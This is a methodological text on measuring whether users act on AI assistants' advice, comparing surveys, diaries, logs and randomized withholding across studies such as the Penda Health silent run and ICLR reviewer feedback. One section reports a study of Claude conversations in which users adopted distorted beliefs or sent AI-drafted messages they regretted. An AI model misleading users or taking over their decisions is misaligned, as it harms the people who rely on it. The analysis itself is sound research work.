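Advice about one's own job is probably easier to remember than one of 40 brief ideas about other people's problems, so users of an assistant may do better than these participants did. But researchers can't make the answers more accurate by keeping only those that users feel sure of, because when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

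## Finding out what the user did after the conversation

The overworked user's conversation ends the day before the meeting, so a researcher needs other evidence of what happened. The user may later misremember the task list as their own idea, but should at least remember whether the manager got it. The main sources of evidence tend to err in fairly predictable directions.

| Source | What it might contain | What it misses | Usual error |
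|---|---|---|---|
| Survey some weeks later | "Yes, I followed the advice" | Which advice, and anything the user has forgotten | Too high |
| Daily diary | "Gave her the list today" | Anything the user does after the diary ends | Too high, though with less forgetting |
| Remark on returning to the chat | "She took two projects off me" | Users who don't return, or return and don't mention it | Too low |
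| Interface record | The user copies a draft of the list | Retyping, and everything outside the product | Too high if copying counts as acting, too low if the user acts elsewhere |
| Outside record | An email to the manager with a list attached | Actions that leave no record, such as a conversation | Too low, apart from coincidental matches |

### Asking people weeks later

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, used a follow-up survey in their trial of personal advice. In July 2025, a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Beforehand, participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about problems in that area, and the researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, each with a different combination of three settings in the chatbot's instructions: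 minimal or extensive safety guidance, general or actionable advice, and access or no access to the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked about hobbies or interests.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants completed a second survey, so dropouts can't have affected the result much. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% reported having followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The 95% interval for the difference is 10 to 22 percentage points.

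The hobby group also received advice from the chatbot, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, and some of them presumably tried the game or recipe it recommended. Others may have answered yes to be agreeable, or counted something they were going to do anyway. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the answers may reflect faulty memory and social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. When most people report following a chatbot's advice after a chat about hobbies, a "yes" is weak evidence that the advice changed anything important.

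The hobby group's 59.5% also isn't the base rate for the advice in the other groups, because its members reported on different advice about different activities. If the chatbot advised people with back pain to walk for half an hour a day, the base rate would be the share of similar people who started walking without that advice.

The groups also received different amounts of advice. The researchers estimate that about 40% of the chatbot's messages in the hobby chats contained advice, compared with about 90% in the others. The analysis treats each person's answer as a yes or a no, so the rate rises with the number of recommendations, as an uptake rate per reply does. If each recommendation had an independent chance of being followed, doubling their number would raise 59.5% to 1 − 0.405², or 84%. The difference in the amount of advice could therefore explain the whole gap.

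The paper doesn't give the exact wording of the question about following advice, which makes the 75.6% hard to interpret. It does give the wording of a later question, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", and reports average answers from people who said they hadn't followed any advice, even though the question didn't apply to them.

The denominators are also unclear. The share of people who reported following advice was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers, yet the overall figure is 75.6%, higher than all three. The topic figures cover 1,698 people, while roughly 1,950 people in the advice groups completed both surveys. For the figures to be consistent, at least 93% of the remaining 250 or so would have to have reported following the advice. More likely, the calculations leave out different people. For example, the researchers asked participants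 straight after the chat whether they had received any advice, and the overall figure may exclude those who answered no. If so, the 59.5% would also cover only the people in the hobby group who said they had received advice.

The trial concluded that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, more than 60% of the time. This is one of its more worrying conclusions, but it relies on two measures that may refer to different recommendations. A model judge rated the stakes of the most prominent recommendation in each conversation, while participants reported whether they had followed any advice from the conversation. Someone whom the chatbot advised to resign and to update their CV could truthfully answer yes after only updating the CV.

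Self-report is more useful for comparing versions of an assistant, because everyone answers the same question about the same kind of advice. Among people who discussed personal problems, 77.7% reported following the advice when the chatbot had their personal details and 73.6% when it didn't. Answers given to please should be about equally common in both groups, unless people are more eager to please a chatbot that knows their details.

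According to the trial's title, people "readily follow" advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, gives a safer description of the same result, that people reported following the advice. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when it was poorly justified, so willingness to follow advice does seem to depend on its quality.

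Longer recall makes these problems worse. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024 about their searches for health information over the past year. Only 63 had used a chatbot, and 30 of those reported following its advice. The paper gives this as 48.4%, which is 30 out of 62, so one person probably skipped the question. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 61%. A person who had consulted a chatbot ten times that year had to summarise their response to ten sets of advice in one answer.

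### Asking every day

Diaries reduce forgetting. In *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?*, Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh (2025) gave 51 people a browser extension that used GPT-4 to answer questions about computer security. On each of ten days, participants asked at least two questions and filled in a survey that evening. For 19 of them, the extension also instructed GPT-4 to explain the risks of ignoring the advice. The other 32 received ordinary answers.

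The survey had one question about whether participants had followed the advice (no, somewhat or yes) and another about whether they planned to. The share of answers that count as successful depends heavily on how the two questions are combined. The second row below is calculated from the averages in the paper, and the other rows are the researchers' own figures.

| What counts as following the advice | With the risk instruction | Without it |
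|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 51% | 40% |
| "Yes" or "somewhat" | 71% | 58% |
| "Yes", or a definite plan to follow it | 66% | 53% |
| "Yes", or a definite or probable plan | 81% | 67% |

The paper describes the difference between 51% and 40% as "actual behavior change", but nobody checked whether participants had changed their settings or passwords. Uneven dropout also weakens the comparison. The researchers assigned equal numbers to each version but analysed only the 19 and 32 people who finished, and these two groups may have differed in enthusiasm. The significance tests appear to treat 1,045 answers as independent, although they came from 51 people. Some participants also said in interviews that they had asked questions just to meet the daily quota, and people have little reason to act on an answer they didn't need.

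An evening survey can also come too early. Someone who learns at noon how to secure a home router may not get round to it until the weekend. Asking users what they plan to do only partly solves this. It is better to repeat the question about the same advice a few days later.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a diary with follow-up questions triggered by participants' later actions. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension called BITE, which prompted them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about subjects such as shopping, travel and homework. When they later opened a related email, such as a booking confirmation, the extension displayed the old conversation and prompted them to rate it again. It captured 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first.

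Participants' trust in a response went down in 32 cases and up in 8. One participant passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed the policy. A survey that measured only the participant's final opinion would suggest that the advice had failed, even though the participant had already acted on it.

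Interviews also turned up cases where users followed only part of a suggestion, which a yes-or-no question would not capture. One participant used an AI travel itinerary to choose sights and hotels but changed the schedule, and said, "I did act on it, mostly, like, not the entirety of it".

Frequent questions can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. After repeated surveys, one participant noticed how often the chatbot agreed with her and became more sceptical of it. Similarly, a diary that asks an overworked user about a task list might remind them to write one. To guard against this, researchers can give the diary to a random half of users, then survey everyone once at the end and compare the two halves.

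### What users mention when they come back

Some users return to a conversation and report what happened without being asked. Relying on these reports requires no follow-up from the researcher and doesn't prompt the user to act, but it leaves out users who don't come back.

Sharma and colleagues searched for such remarks in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no bearing on whether Claude might mislead users or take over their decisions. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how serious this risk was in the rest. If it found a moderate or severe risk, it looked for signs that the harm had happened.

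The signs of action were that the user had done what the AI drafted or coached and then regretted it. Users typically said they "sent it", meaning a message to a partner, former partner or relative, and added remarks such as "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Opus 4.5 detected these signs in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270.

Regret is a poor sign of a false belief, because people who still hold the belief don't regret it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for users who had adopted a distorted view of reality and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. They found this in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and most of these users still expressed the belief. They found no cases of users adopting a moral judgement that went against their own values, but they don't take this as evidence that there were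 none, since people may not notice such a change for years.

Neither rate measures how often users act on Claude's suggestions. A user who sends a message Claude drafted, gets a kind reply and thanks Claude has acted on a suggestion, but isn't counted in the 0.018%.

The researchers think both rates are probably lower bounds because they searched one conversation at a time. A user who sent a message on Monday and regretted it on Tuesday would count only if they returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. Users also don't notice some harms. The first screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk.

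False alarms raise the measured rates. If the models wrongly marked one conversation in 10,000, 150 of the 270 would be false alarms. In the researchers' checks, over 95% of Opus 4.5's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but this doesn't establish how often it mistakes a plan for a completed action. The rates are probably still too low, because much of what users do never appears in the conversation.

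Users say more about what they did when a task continues in stages. Some users asked for the next message to a romantic interest as soon as they had sent the last one, so the conversation recorded what they did at each stage. The overworked user has no such reason to return after a successful meeting, but might well come back for help if their manager reacted badly. Bad outcomes would then be reported more often than good ones, making the advice look worse than it was.

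A small survey can help correct for users who don't report back. Suppose 1,000 users receive a suggestion to give their manager a list, and 60 later mention doing it. The true number could be anywhere from 60 to 1,000. If the researcher then contacts a random 100 of the other 940, and 20 of them say they did it, the estimate becomes 60 + 0.2 × 940, or about 250 users. This estimate still has the usual weaknesses of self-report, but it no longer depends on which users chose to return.

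### What the interface records

Products often log whether a user copies, accepts, edits or keeps a suggestion. These logs identify the exact suggestion and time, and they don't depend on the user's memory or politeness. They are strong evidence that the user acted if the suggested action takes place inside the product, such as inserting a line of code, but they show only a step towards an action that takes place elsewhere.

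A user who copies a drafted email may not send it, since people also copy text to translate it or to get a second opinion from another assistant. A copy log also misses people who retype what they read. Rahman and colleagues' participants couldn't paste anything into their advice, so the log would have been empty for everyone, even though they reused some of the assistant's words. Edits are ambiguous because a user may be adapting a suggestion or removing it. Checking what remains after a day or a week catches deletions, as GitHub's count of retained characters does.

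A person can also keep AI text without knowing what is in it. *TraceMind* tested this with 62 people aged 18 to 30, who each wrote an announcement or a post looking for a roommate with help from GPT-5.4. They then answered multiple-choice questions about details in their own finished text, such as a check-in time. They answered correctly, which the study calls "uptake", for 881 of 1,187 details (74.2%). Each question had four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 66% of the details tested and were about to publish their text without knowing the other third.

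Users recognised details they had copied in the AI's exact words about as often (73.7%) as those that appeared in other words (74.5%). Recognition rose more clearly with later editing, from 67.7% of details they never edited to 76.3% of those they edited once and 79.4% of those they revised repeatedly. This may be because editing helps people remember, or because they edit the parts they care about.

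All but 13 of the 1,187 details matched something in an earlier AI message. Participants had instructions about what to include and may have passed them on to GPT-5.4, which would then have repeated them, so the matches don't show that the AI thought of 99% of the content. Participants recognised all 13 of the other details, but 13 is too few to prove much.

The researchers also trained a system to predict from mouse movements, scrolling, copying and editing whether a participant would recognise a given detail. Given one recognised and one unrecognised detail picked at random, the system scores the recognised one higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used ordinary counts of clicks, scrolling, copying and time on screen reached 62%, slightly worse than one that used only the text and its context (65%). The full system did better because it followed each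 detail from the chat through successive drafts, so it could detect when someone had gone back to check it.

An assistant could use such predictions to point out parts of a draft that the user has probably not read. The predictions are less useful for measuring action. If the roommate post goes online with an AI-written rule about overnight guests, the user has published the rule whether or not they noticed it. If they didn't notice it, they can hardly have decided to adopt it, and a follow-up survey would probably miss it.

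### Records from elsewhere

Records such as bookings, purchases, emails and calendars can confirm that something happened without relying on anyone's report of it. They can also show actions that the product never recorded, such as the brand searches in *From Prompt to Purchase*. The researcher still has to decide which record belongs to which suggestion, and so faces the problems of resemblance and coincidence again.

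BITE matched emails to conversations by topic and then by shared vocabulary. The second test required a *Jaccard similarity* (the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either) above 0.5. This rule can miss real matches when the texts differ in length. If a conversation contains 200 different words and a booking confirmation contains 80, the score can't exceed 80/200, or 0.4, even if the conversation includes every word in the email. A looser rule could accept false matches, because a confirmation for a trip the user had planned months earlier also mentions flights and hotels.

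Gebreegziabher and colleagues use a match only to trigger a question to the user, not as proof that the user acted or that the AI was the reason. This is sensible because the email is better evidence of when something happened, while the user can better explain what it was. The method misses anything that produces no email, and participants reported that some of their conversations took place on phones, where the extension couldn't record them.

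### Whether people know what influenced them

A user who correctly remembers giving the manager a list can still be wrong about why they did it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an early experiment, suggested that people underestimate ChatGPT's influence on them. Participants read an argument from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then judged a dilemma of that kind. Their judgements tended to follow the argument they had read, but 80% believed they would have made the same judgement without it.

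In later work, Gebreegziabher and colleagues used daily check-ins to ask three questions that people often treat as one: how much the AI had affected participants' thinking, how much they agreed with it and whether they had acted on its recommendation. Agreement and action stayed high throughout the two weeks, while felt influence varied and dropped at several of the later check-ins. Participants may have been acting on advice that matched what they already thought, or they may have stopped noticing its effect. Averages from eight people aren't enough to tell which, but the researchers could not have seen the difference if they had asked only one of the three questions.

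People can also feel more influenced than they were. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but their later donations didn't differ between the groups, including one that received no advice.

Asking people how they would have responded to different advice is no more reliable. Each evening, Duesterwald and colleagues also showed participants the answer the other version of the assistant would have given. Both groups said they would have been at least slightly more likely to follow that answer than the one they had received. They can't both have been right on average unless each version worked better on the people who didn't get it. Participants' preferences also depended on how they were asked. Both groups gave the original answer a higher average score for helpfulness when they rated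 the two separately, but favoured the alternative when they compared the two directly.

A follow-up survey should therefore ask about the action first, without mentioning the assistant. The overworked user could first answer "Have you given your manager anything in writing about your workload this month?", then describe what it was, and finally say where the idea came from. Users can't tell from the first question which answer is desired, and it is just as clear to someone who never saw the suggestion.

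## Withholding the suggestion at random

Nobody can observe what the overworked user would have done without the suggestion about the task list, but a researcher can estimate it for a group of users by choosing at random who sees the suggestion. The users who don't see it are the *withheld arm*, and the base rate is how often they take the suggested action anyway.

### Setting up the two groups

For the task list, the experiment has five steps.

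1. Decide what to suggest. Whenever a conversation reaches the point where the assistant would recommend a list, the software writes and stores the suggestion, whichever group the user will join.
2. Randomise. The software assigns each user to one of two groups with equal probability and records the result.
3. Show or hide. One group gets the reply with the sentence about the list, and the other gets the same reply without it.
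4. Look for the action. The same detector searches both groups over the same detection window, which starts for the withheld arm when the suggestion would have appeared.
5. Compare everyone as assigned, including users who closed the chat without reading the reply.

The two groups should then be alike on average in everything except the suggestion. Similar shares of each group will have a sister who recommends writing things down or a manager who has already asked for a list, even if the logs record neither.

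Suppose 210 of the 500 users who saw the suggestion give their manager a list, and 150 of the 500 in the withheld arm do so too. The estimated effect is 42% − 30%, or 12 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.42 × 0.58/500 + 0.30 × 0.70/500) = 0.030

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 6 to 18 points. The 12 points estimate the average of Y₁ − Y₀, the difference the suggestion made to each user.

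Detecting smaller effects requires far more users. The experiment would need about 3,800 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33%.

If the same detector is used for both groups, its false alarms add about the same amount to both rates and mostly cancel out in the difference. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by the detector's Youden's J. With a J of 0.75, a measured difference of 12 points implies a true difference of 16.

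Comparing the two groups only works if the detector is equally accurate in both, which is doubtful when the evidence comes from the chat itself. Users who got the idea from the assistant have more reason to tell it how the meeting went. Suppose 40% of each group bring a list, and 30% of the list-bringers who saw the suggestion mention the list later, compared with 10% of those who didn't see it. The detector would find lists for 12% and 4% of users, an apparent effect of 8 points when the true effect is zero. It is safer to ask both groups the same neutral question about what they have given their manager, or to use an outside record. If a model judge labels the answers, it shouldn't have access to the assistant's messages or to which group a user belongs to.

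### Running the tool silently

In a *silent run*, the tool generates advice for the control group as usual but hides it. The researcher then knows which control users would have received the suggestion, and can exclude everyone for whom the tool did not generate it.

Suppose an experiment has 10,000 users and the assistant would recommend a list to only 1,000 of them, 500 in each group. If the suggestion raises the rate by 12 points among those 1,000, it raises it by only 1.2 points among all 10,000. With a base rate of 30% throughout, the 95% interval for that 1.2-point difference would be about −0.6 to 3.0 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing only the 1,000 gives the clear result above.

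*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent run at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the patient's electronic record whenever the clinician moved on from a field such as diagnosis or medications. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Serious problems triggered a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

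From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", making the same checks and logging the colours without displaying them. The study compared 57 clinicians who saw the alerts with 49 who didn't. It reports a total of 39,849 patient visits, but the counts for the two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

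Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on alerts was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's final check of some part of the record was still red. The share began at 35–40% in both groups, then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't.

The silent run also shows how often red flags disappear without an alert. In the control group, 45–50% of visits started with a red result and about 40% ended with one. Clinicians may have noticed their own mistakes, or GPT-4o may have judged the same record differently the second time. By the end of the study, 35% of visits in the alert group started red and 20% ended red. Without the control group, a reader might have credited the alerts with that whole 15-point drop.

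The share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35% in the alert group but held steady in the control group. Clinicians in the alert group had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes without needing an alert. If Penda had randomised visits instead of clinicians, the same clinician would have seen alerts for one patient and not for the next, and what they learned from the alerts would have carried over to the control visits. For the same reason, researchers studying an assistant should randomise users rather than individual messages.

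This learning complicates a comparison limited to visits with a red result. Diagnostic errors were 31.5% lower in the alert group for those visits, compared with 16.0% lower overall. But once clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes, the alert group's red visits involved the remaining ones, so those visits were no longer comparable to the control group's. Limiting the analysis to each person's first suggestion, shown or hidden, avoids this problem.

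A clinician can also clear a red flag by editing the record without treating the patient any differently. As a separate check, 108 physicians who knew nothing about AI Consult rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In visits from March on, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the alert group, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. They too judged records, so better note-taking could explain part of the improvement. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the alert group's patients and 4.3% of the control group's said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

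These results reflect coaching as well as the alerts. In March, Penda began telling clinicians in the alert group how their left-in-red rates compared with their colleagues' and recognising those who used the tool well. In February, before the coaching began, the alert group's treatment errors were only 4% lower than the control group's, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda was also making the tool faster that month, so the coaching may not explain all of the later improvement. Isolating the effect of the alerts would have required giving the control group similar coaching about clinical mistakes.

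A silent run can also record a dangerous error that nobody sees in time. Researchers should therefore always show urgent warnings and randomly withhold only ordinary advice to measure its effect.

### Adopted suggestions without a base rate

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report a large randomised trial, with no silent run, at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, mostly asking them to make vague criticisms more specific. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive this feedback.

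Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control reviews. Because the feedback arrived about an hour after a review was submitted, the researchers counted a control review as updated only if the edit came at least an hour after submission. Otherwise, typo fixes made in the first few minutes would have raised the control group's rate.

The 17-point gap compares only part of the feedback group with the whole control group, though. Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 2,692 received none because the system found nothing to improve, and another 829 because the feedback failed automatic quality tests. The 26.6% excludes these reviews, but the 9.4% includes their counterparts in the control group. Comparing everyone as assigned would give an effect of 13 points if reviewers updated none of the 3,521, and about 14 if they updated them as often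 as the controls. Generating feedback for the control reviews without showing it would have identified those that needed none, so the researchers could have excluded such reviews from both groups.

The trial also shows why the comparison should be between the randomly assigned groups. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words and control reviews by 7, so being selected added an average of 14 words. Reviews that were updated after feedback grew by 80 words. But reviewers chose whether to update, and those who had submitted early were more likely to do so. Some of the reviewers who updated would probably have expanded their reviews without feedback, so 80 words is not the effect of receiving it.

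Thakkar and colleagues then used a model judge to count adopted suggestions. The judge compared the original and revised versions of each updated review and marked 12,222 of the system's 69,836 suggestions (17.5%) as incorporated. In a test on 222 suggestions, the judge accepted 13 of the 90 that a human labeller had marked as not incorporated, a false positive rate of 14% (specificity 86%). The researchers report a rate of 5.9% because they divide the 13 by all 222 suggestions. They looked again at the disagreements and decided that the judge had been right about most of them, but rechecking only the disagreements is unlikely to lower a judge's measured accuracy. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the original human labels reduces the count of incorporated suggestions from 12,222 to about 11,400.

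Neither figure has a base rate, because the system never ran on control reviews. Nobody knows what it would have suggested for them, or how often their reviewers made the same changes unprompted, such as adding a missing reference. The 17.5% is therefore a rate of uptake. Measuring the system's influence requires the comparison of update rates.

The researchers could still do the missing silent run if they have the first and final versions of the control reviews. They would run the same system on the first versions and use the same judge to look for its suggestions in the final ones. At the reported rate of about 50 cents per review, generating the suggestions would cost roughly $11,000.

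### Users who ignore the suggestion, or ask for it

Users may not read a suggestion they are shown. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a Chinese public hospital a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits, and only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. The chatbot usually added cautions when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time.

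Patients' treatment moved in the same direction as the advice. The offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. These are the effects of offering the chatbot, averaged over everyone who received the offer. To estimate the effect of using it, the researcher divides by the difference in use between the groups:

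effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in the share who used it

For prescriptions this gives 4.6/0.17, or 27 points, and for tests 2.7/0.17, or 16 points. The division assumes that the offer changed nothing for patients who ignored it. The result applies only to the kind of patient who takes up such an offer. These patients were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. A hospital deciding whether to provide a chatbot needs the undivided figures, 4.6 and 2.7 points, because it can't make patients use one. In the task-list experiment, if only 60% of the first group read the sentence, the effect on those readers would be 12/0.6, or 20 points.

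Chen and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot in the hospital experiment had affected patients who weren't offered it. A doctor who kept meeting patients with AI advice might have started prescribing less to everyone, which would hide part of the effect. They therefore randomised the doctors too, so that some saw no patients with access to the chatbot. Among patients without access, treatment didn't differ between the two sets of doctors. A similar problem could arise with the task list if several users work for the same manager, who might receive one good list and then ask the whole team for one. Randomising whole teams would address this.

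A user in the withheld arm may also ask for the withheld advice. Someone who types "How do I get her to see how much I'm doing?" will probably hear about a list anyway. Forbidding the assistant to mention the list would make its answer oddly unhelpful, and some users would leave or look for advice elsewhere. It is better to let the assistant answer, record the exposure, and keep the user in the withheld arm for the analysis.

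Dropping such users would exaggerate the effect, because people who ask for help are often the ones most likely to act. Suppose 100 of the 500 users in the withheld arm ask and are told about the list, and 50 of them make one. Of the other 400, 100 make one, or 25%. Comparing that 25% with the 42% in the arm shown the suggestion gives an effect of 17 points. Comparing everyone as assigned gives 30% against 42%, an effect of 12 points. Everyone in the shown arm saw the suggestion, as did 20% of the withheld arm, so the effect of seeing it is 12/0.8, or 15 points, for users who would see it only if the assistant volunteered it.

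### Conversations that diverge

Hiding one sentence in a conversation can change everything that follows, whereas a film service can hide one recommendation and keep the rest of the page the same. A user who reads about the list may ask how to lay it out, and the assistant may then recommend putting the most urgent projects first and offer to write a draft. A user who never sees the sentence may ask about resigning. After ten turns, the two conversations may have little in common beyond their opening.

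The 12 points therefore include the effect of the follow-up advice, the draft and any reminders that came after the original sentence. A product team usually needs this total, because removing the suggestion from the product would also remove its consequences. The total is less useful for judging whether a single sentence is persuasive.

Comparing only users who had equally long conversations about work would not isolate the suggestion's effect, because the suggestion affects how long people talk about work. A user in the withheld arm who stays on the subject for ten turns without encouragement is probably more worried than one whose ten turns were about formatting a list. Once researchers select users by what they did after the suggestion, the groups are no longer random, though it is safe to match users on anything that happened earlier.

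Software also has to keep the withheld suggestion out of the text the assistant reads before its next reply and out of any memory it carries into later conversations. Otherwise the assistant may refer to "the list we discussed" and reveal the suggestion to the user.

The software must also write the hidden suggestion from the user's own conversation, since a standard prompt could produce different advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people could win a £97 lottery prize and had to decide in advance how much of it to give to charity. The model gave away the full £97 in all 20 trials when the researchers put the decision to it directly, but when it advised participants and named a sum, the average was £36.7. A researcher who used £97 as the hidden suggestion would have compared users' choices with advice that few of them were likely to receive.

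Even with this precaution, only the first withheld suggestion gives a clean comparison. By the time a second one is due, the two groups have had different conversations and may need different advice. The researcher can randomise again, but the second result will apply to users who have already been through the first round. If the researcher replaces the withheld suggestion with other advice, the experiment compares two suggestions, which the next section covers.

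### What the control group gets instead

Many studies withhold the whole assistant rather than one suggestion, so the result depends on what the control group does instead. In *People prefer AI to human advice*, the control group decided about lottery money straight away. The other participants stated a preference, chatted for an average of four minutes with ChatGPT or five with another person, and then made their final decision.

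| Group | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from AI | £25.8 | £21.9–29.7 |
| Advice from a person | £28.3 | £24.5–32.2 |
| No advice | £30.4 | £26.2–34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, despite the AI's higher ratings for trustworthiness and persuasiveness. Human and AI advisers gave similar advice, which may be why donations were similar. When human advisers suggested a sum, it averaged £35.9, compared with £36.7 for the AI.

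The result is weaker evidence that advice has no effect at all. People who consulted the AI gave £4.6 less on average than those who received no advice, with a 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more. Besides the advice, they had a conversation, a few minutes to think, and the commitment of stating a preference first, all of which the controls lacked. These differences could push donations in opposite directions. A control group that stated a preference and then spent four minutes thinking alone would separate the effects of the advice and conversation from those of commitment and time to think.

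In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, a website with personalised information, filing instructions and evidence for appealing against their property tax. A random half also got a chatbot on the site, and 78% of that half used it. The chatbot raised the share of households that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. With groups this size, a simple 95% interval for the effect is about 1 to 17 percentage points. Since both groups could read the same material, access to information doesn't explain the increase. Some of the additional households that filed without an agent might otherwise have hired one, so the total number of appeals may have risen by less.

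Other studies let the control group use whatever methods they normally would. In Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of a medical problem, listed conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had to consult a different language model. Most people in the control group relied on web searches or their own knowledge.

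The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers in each group included one. At least 47% of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition therefore ended with an answer that left it out, even if every participant who listed one had heard it from the model. Participants had some reason to be selective, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were correct. But the conditions participants listed were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

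The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, but the groups were about equally accurate in choosing what to do. This is good evidence that these models, now well behind the best available, were no improvement on people's usual methods. The comparison can't show what a particular suggestion changed. If a model mentions meningitis and the participant lists it, the participant may already have thought of it when reading about the sudden headache. To find out, a researcher would have to give some participants the same conversation up to that point but withhold the word "meningitis".

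Zac and Gal used a narrower alternative in a shopping experiment with real purchases, comparing chatbots such as GPT and Gemini with a traditional search tool. A control like this shows what changes when a shop replaces its search box with a chatbot, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's recommendations from the effect of shopping by conversation.

| What the control group gets | What the comparison measures |
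|---|---|
| The same reply without one suggestion | The effect of that suggestion and everything that follows from it |
| The same tool, running silently | The effect of seeing the tool's advice |
| The same information without a chatbot | What the chatbot adds to the information |
| A search tool or any usual method | Whether the assistant does better than the alternative |
| Advice from a person | The difference between AI and human advice |
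| A chat about another subject | The effect of discussing the problem, including any advice |
| An immediate decision | The combined effect of advice, conversation and time to think |

In the British trial of personal advice, participants who chatted about hobbies spent as much time with a chatbot as those who received advice, but their chats gave them no chance to think the problem through.

An experiment can include more than one of these controls. Suppose a third group of 500 overworked users never talks to the assistant, and 22% of them give their manager a list. In the withheld arm, 30% did, so the rest of the conversation appears to have added 8 points, perhaps because describing the workload made people more determined to do something about it. The sentence about the list added another 12. With only the first and third groups, the researcher would have found a 20-point effect and might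 have credited all of it to the suggestion.

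## Varying what is suggested

Instead of withholding a suggestion from some users, a researcher can give everyone a suggestion and randomise its content. Half of the overworked users might read "Write a one-page list of your current tasks and show it to your manager", and the other half "Ask your manager for a fifteen-minute meeting every week". Nobody gets an oddly incomplete reply, and both conversations can go on to discuss how to carry out the advice, so they should diverge less than when one group hears nothing. The measured effect on lists is

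P(list | list suggested) − P(list | meeting suggested)

Varying what is suggested compares the suggestion with other advice instead of with silence. Suppose 42% of users advised to bring a list do so, compared with 26% of users advised to ask for a meeting, a difference of 16 percentage points. If 30% would have brought a list after neither suggestion, as in the withheld arm described earlier, the suggestion about the list accounts for only 12 of those points. The other 4 come from users who would have brought a list but asked for a meeting instead. Without a third group that receives neither suggestion, the researcher can't separate these two effects.

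### Advice that few people would choose unaided

People would often do what good advice recommends without hearing it, which leaves little room for influence. If 88 out of 100 people would choose an option unaided, even a perfectly persuasive assistant can change only 12 decisions. Agreement is much more informative when few people would choose the suggested option unaided, and one way to arrange this is to have the assistant recommend a mistake.

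Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did this with two invented investment funds. Participants decided how much of a fixed income to invest in each of six periods, then chose a fund. Both funds tracked the same index, but one charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, an investment of 100 units would be worth 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 after fees in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second. The second fund is therefore better for someone investing 100 units, whatever the index does, but the first is better for anyone investing 66 units or less.

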